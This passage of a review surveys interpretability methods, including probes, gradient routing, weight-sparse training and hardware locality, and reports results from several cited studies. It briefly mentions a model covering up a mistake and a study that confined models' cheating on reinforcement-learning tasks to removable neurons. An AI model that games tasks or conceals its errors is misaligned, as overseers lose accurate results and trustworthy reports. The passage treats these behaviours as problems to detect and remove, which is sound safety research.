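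Two leading teams have moved towards uses of this kind. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, away from fully decomposing models and towards monitoring them and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons include the urgency of current safety work, so the shift doesn't mean the team thinks full decomposition is impossible.

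Investigating causes takes more evidence than monitoring. A probe can detect that a model is covering up a mistake without showing why. To explain the cover-up, researchers have to change the model's internal state and show that its behaviour changes as a result. They only have to show this for that incident, which is a much weaker claim than saying that one set of units is responsible for all such behaviour.

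## Training models so that the assumptions hold

Ordinary training rewards a language model for predicting text, whether or not each function has its own neurons. Some researchers have therefore changed the training to make localisation easier. Gradient routing enforces specialisation by controlling which parameters learn from which data. Weight-sparse training removes most of the connections between units, in the hope that the units will specialise. The benefit of either method depends on how much ordinary training already separates functions.

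### Decoding a function and detaching it

A model's activations can reveal the subject of a text even if no neurons are set aside for that subject. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4 on biology texts, and 4 and 3 on history texts. A probe that subtracts the first from the second gets +1 for biology and −1 for history, so it always identifies the subject correctly. But both neurons are active on both subjects, so zeroing either one is likely to damage the model's performance on both.

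Armstrong and colleagues, who found the double dissociation between languages, compared languages with school subjects in the same three models. For each neuron, they calculated

share_d = M_d / (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄)

where M_d is the average size of the neuron's activation on domain d. A neuron with no preference among four domains has a share of 25% in each. To reach 60% in one domain, it must be 4.5 times as active there as on the average of the other three.

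None of the models' 939,008 neurons reached 60% for a school subject, although a probe could identify the subject with more than 85% accuracy. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons reached 60% for a language or computer code. When the 2% of neurons most selective for a subject were zeroed, the average damage to that subject was at most 2.4 times the damage to the other domains. Zeroing the same share for a language or code left the other domains almost unharmed.

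The ablations are better evidence than the shares. Four sets of 2% cover almost 8% of a model's neurons, so even for languages, most neurons in the sets must have been below 60%. A ratio of 2.4 suggests that subjects are slightly detachable. The study measured multiple-choice accuracy for subjects but the prediction of ordinary text for languages.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that functions separate only where the training data were separate at the level of tokens. Chinese and English text have few tokens in common, so they mostly update different neurons, while biology and history texts share most of their vocabulary and grammar. Their conclusion is an inference, because they compared finished models and never varied the training data. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, which determine the model's next token. Removing them might therefore stop a model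 writing Chinese without erasing what it learned from Chinese texts. A direct test would be to train two models on the same texts, give biology its own tokens in only one, and see whether that model develops biology neurons.

Functions that are active separately may still not be detachable. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes networks whose layers consist of several modules. For each input, only the most active module in a layer runs, so only that module learns from the classification error. If all the modules run during training, their activity can still differ between classes of input, but they don't learn to work independently of the rest of the layer.

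Discouraging groups of neurons from interacting may not be enough either. A 2025 study by Golechha and colleagues, cited in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), found that a training penalty on such interactions made circuits smaller but did not increase specialisation by task.

### Choosing where a model learns

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask:

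w ← w − η · m(x) · ∂L(x)/∂w

Here L(x) is the model's error on example x, η is the step size, and m(x) is a mask whose value the researcher chooses for each weight and kind of example. If m(x) is 0, training on x doesn't change the weight. The model still uses every weight to process x, because the mask affects only learning.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. They apply the mask to the gradients that flow back through chosen activations, which has a similar effect. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the images from those numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the rest. A second network, trained to rebuild every digit from the last 16 numbers alone, succeeded only with 5 to 9. For the other digits, it produced almost the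 same image every time.

Routing can also gather related functions that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to a single coordinate of a language model's residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "California", "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". The researchers call this absorption. Once some units have begun to handle a topic, they reduce the model's errors on related text, so the other units learn less from it. Absorption makes routing work with incomplete labels, but it also means that a region can perform functions its label doesn't cover.

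In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Zeroing those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so the neurons were clearly not exclusive to virology. After brief retraining on web pages and then on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology texts and 0.03 above it on web pages. The remaining damage was therefore specific to virology, but much smaller.

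Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to prevent such general damage. They masked the changes to the weights themselves. They also set the reserved units to zero on some of the text the model was meant to retain, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. In a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish.

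They also left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the units reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked into the rest of the model. The gradients fit the absorption account, because unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those units even without a mask.

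The method also worked for knowledge of a subject. In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues confined knowledge of biology to one attention head and 64 neurons per layer. At any given level of general performance, removing these units left the model worse at biology than filtering biology articles out of the training data did. Restoring the lost performance took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 after a standard unlearning method. The method needed about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

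Roland and colleagues extended routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added small modules to each MLP layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and switched modules off to remove the corresponding abilities. They measured what remained of an ability as the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would be enough to reach the same loss.

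When only half of the training data was labelled, the figure for the removed subjects was 60% with routing and 85% with filtering. Lower is better, though even a model that never sees a subject learns much of the language used to write about it. With complete labels, routing closely matched filtering at every size tested. Roland and colleagues caution that heavily overlapping abilities may be impossible to separate. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

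Gradient routing enforces specialisation in a chosen region, and several groups have tested this by ablation. It does not enforce specialisation in each neuron, or sparse activity. It also isn't evidence about where an ordinary model handles virology, because the researchers chose the location. But it does limit how the results from Armstrong and colleagues can be interpreted. If training can make biology and virology largely separable with modest drawbacks, then they fail to separate in ordinary models at least partly because of how those models learn, and not only because of the subjects themselves.

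Researchers have begun to adapt routing to existing models. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, confined cheating on tasks to neurons added to a frozen model, and removing those neurons almost eliminated the cheating. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) goes further by retraining the original experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts. The original experts train on general text without the removable ones, so the hazardous knowledge already in the original experts should decay.

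### Removing most of the connections

Weight-sparse training limits the connections between units without specifying what each unit does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They still calculated gradients for the zeroed weights, so a connection could return if it became useful.

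To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they fixed everything outside a candidate circuit at its average value and searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit from the intact model severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

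The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 could serve other functions, and Gao and colleagues found that only some of the circuit's units had a single meaning across all the training text. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

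The method therefore guarantees sparse weights but not specialised units. The researchers enforced sparse activity separately by allowing only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

Studying one circuit also led to a correct prediction about the intact model. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens to decide whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. A long enough nested list should therefore make the model use one closing bracket where two are needed, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a similar method.

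The circuit sizes are less reliable. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the difference in size on three tasks in English, but found that the search could also assemble circuits the model doesn't use. In a nonsense task, the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 units got this right more than 95% of the time, while the sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10.

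In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Drori searched for circuits using only pairs of one male and one female, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person also gives the right answer. Many of the resulting circuits used this shortcut and failed when both people were of the same sex. The intact model was right on 81% of same-sex pairs, so it must have been using a different method.

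Drori points out that these failures are evidence against the search, not against sparse training. Drori also set the deleted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages. Setting them to zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Still, the 16-fold difference shows how few units can be made to do a task after everything else has been disabled, and the model may normally use more.

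Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this problem by testing one weight at a time on general text. They set the weight to zero, and a language model writes a rule for which tokens the change affects. The rule passes if restoring the weight only on the tokens that fit the rule undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only on the other tokens undoes no more than 25%.

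On new text, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models reliably passed the test for having one describable role, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The models that scored 9.6% and 1.5% had the same architecture, so sparsity is the likely cause of the difference between them. But even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights did not pass reliably.

In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that zeroing weights is a simple way to ensure that no interference weights remain. However, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions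 of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models ever to match the best dense ones.

One proposal for ordinary models is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In a first trial, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write the other type. A second trial, on a different task, had a weaker effect. Both trials used the same four-layer dense model. They show that a sparse model can suggest useful interventions in a small dense model, but not that the dense model has equally small circuits.

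### Restricting communication in the hardware

Seet and colleagues propose to enforce locality through the hardware. They start from two kinds of model that are easy to interpret. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and a generalised additive model adds up a separate function of each feature:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n)

In a model without interaction terms, we can read off what x₁ contributes because its effect doesn't depend on the other features. For the same reason, the model can't represent XOR, where the effect of one input depends entirely on the other. Adding interaction terms makes the model more powerful but harder to interpret. Seet and colleagues argue that hardware with slow, narrow connections would force a network to use fewer interactions, and that more capable nodes could make up for the lost communication.

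They argue by analogy, not from an intervention on a trained model. Even if the analogy holds, slow connections would enforce something closer to sparse weights than to specialisation, and a more capable node could perform several functions at once. Their example of such a network is the brain, and they concede that its neurons are hard to describe in familiar mathematical terms. The nearest experimental evidence they cite is Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which penalises connections between distant neurons. It made networks more modular and easier to interpret with little loss of performance, but only on small tasks, and the distances were between positions that the researchers had assigned to the neurons.
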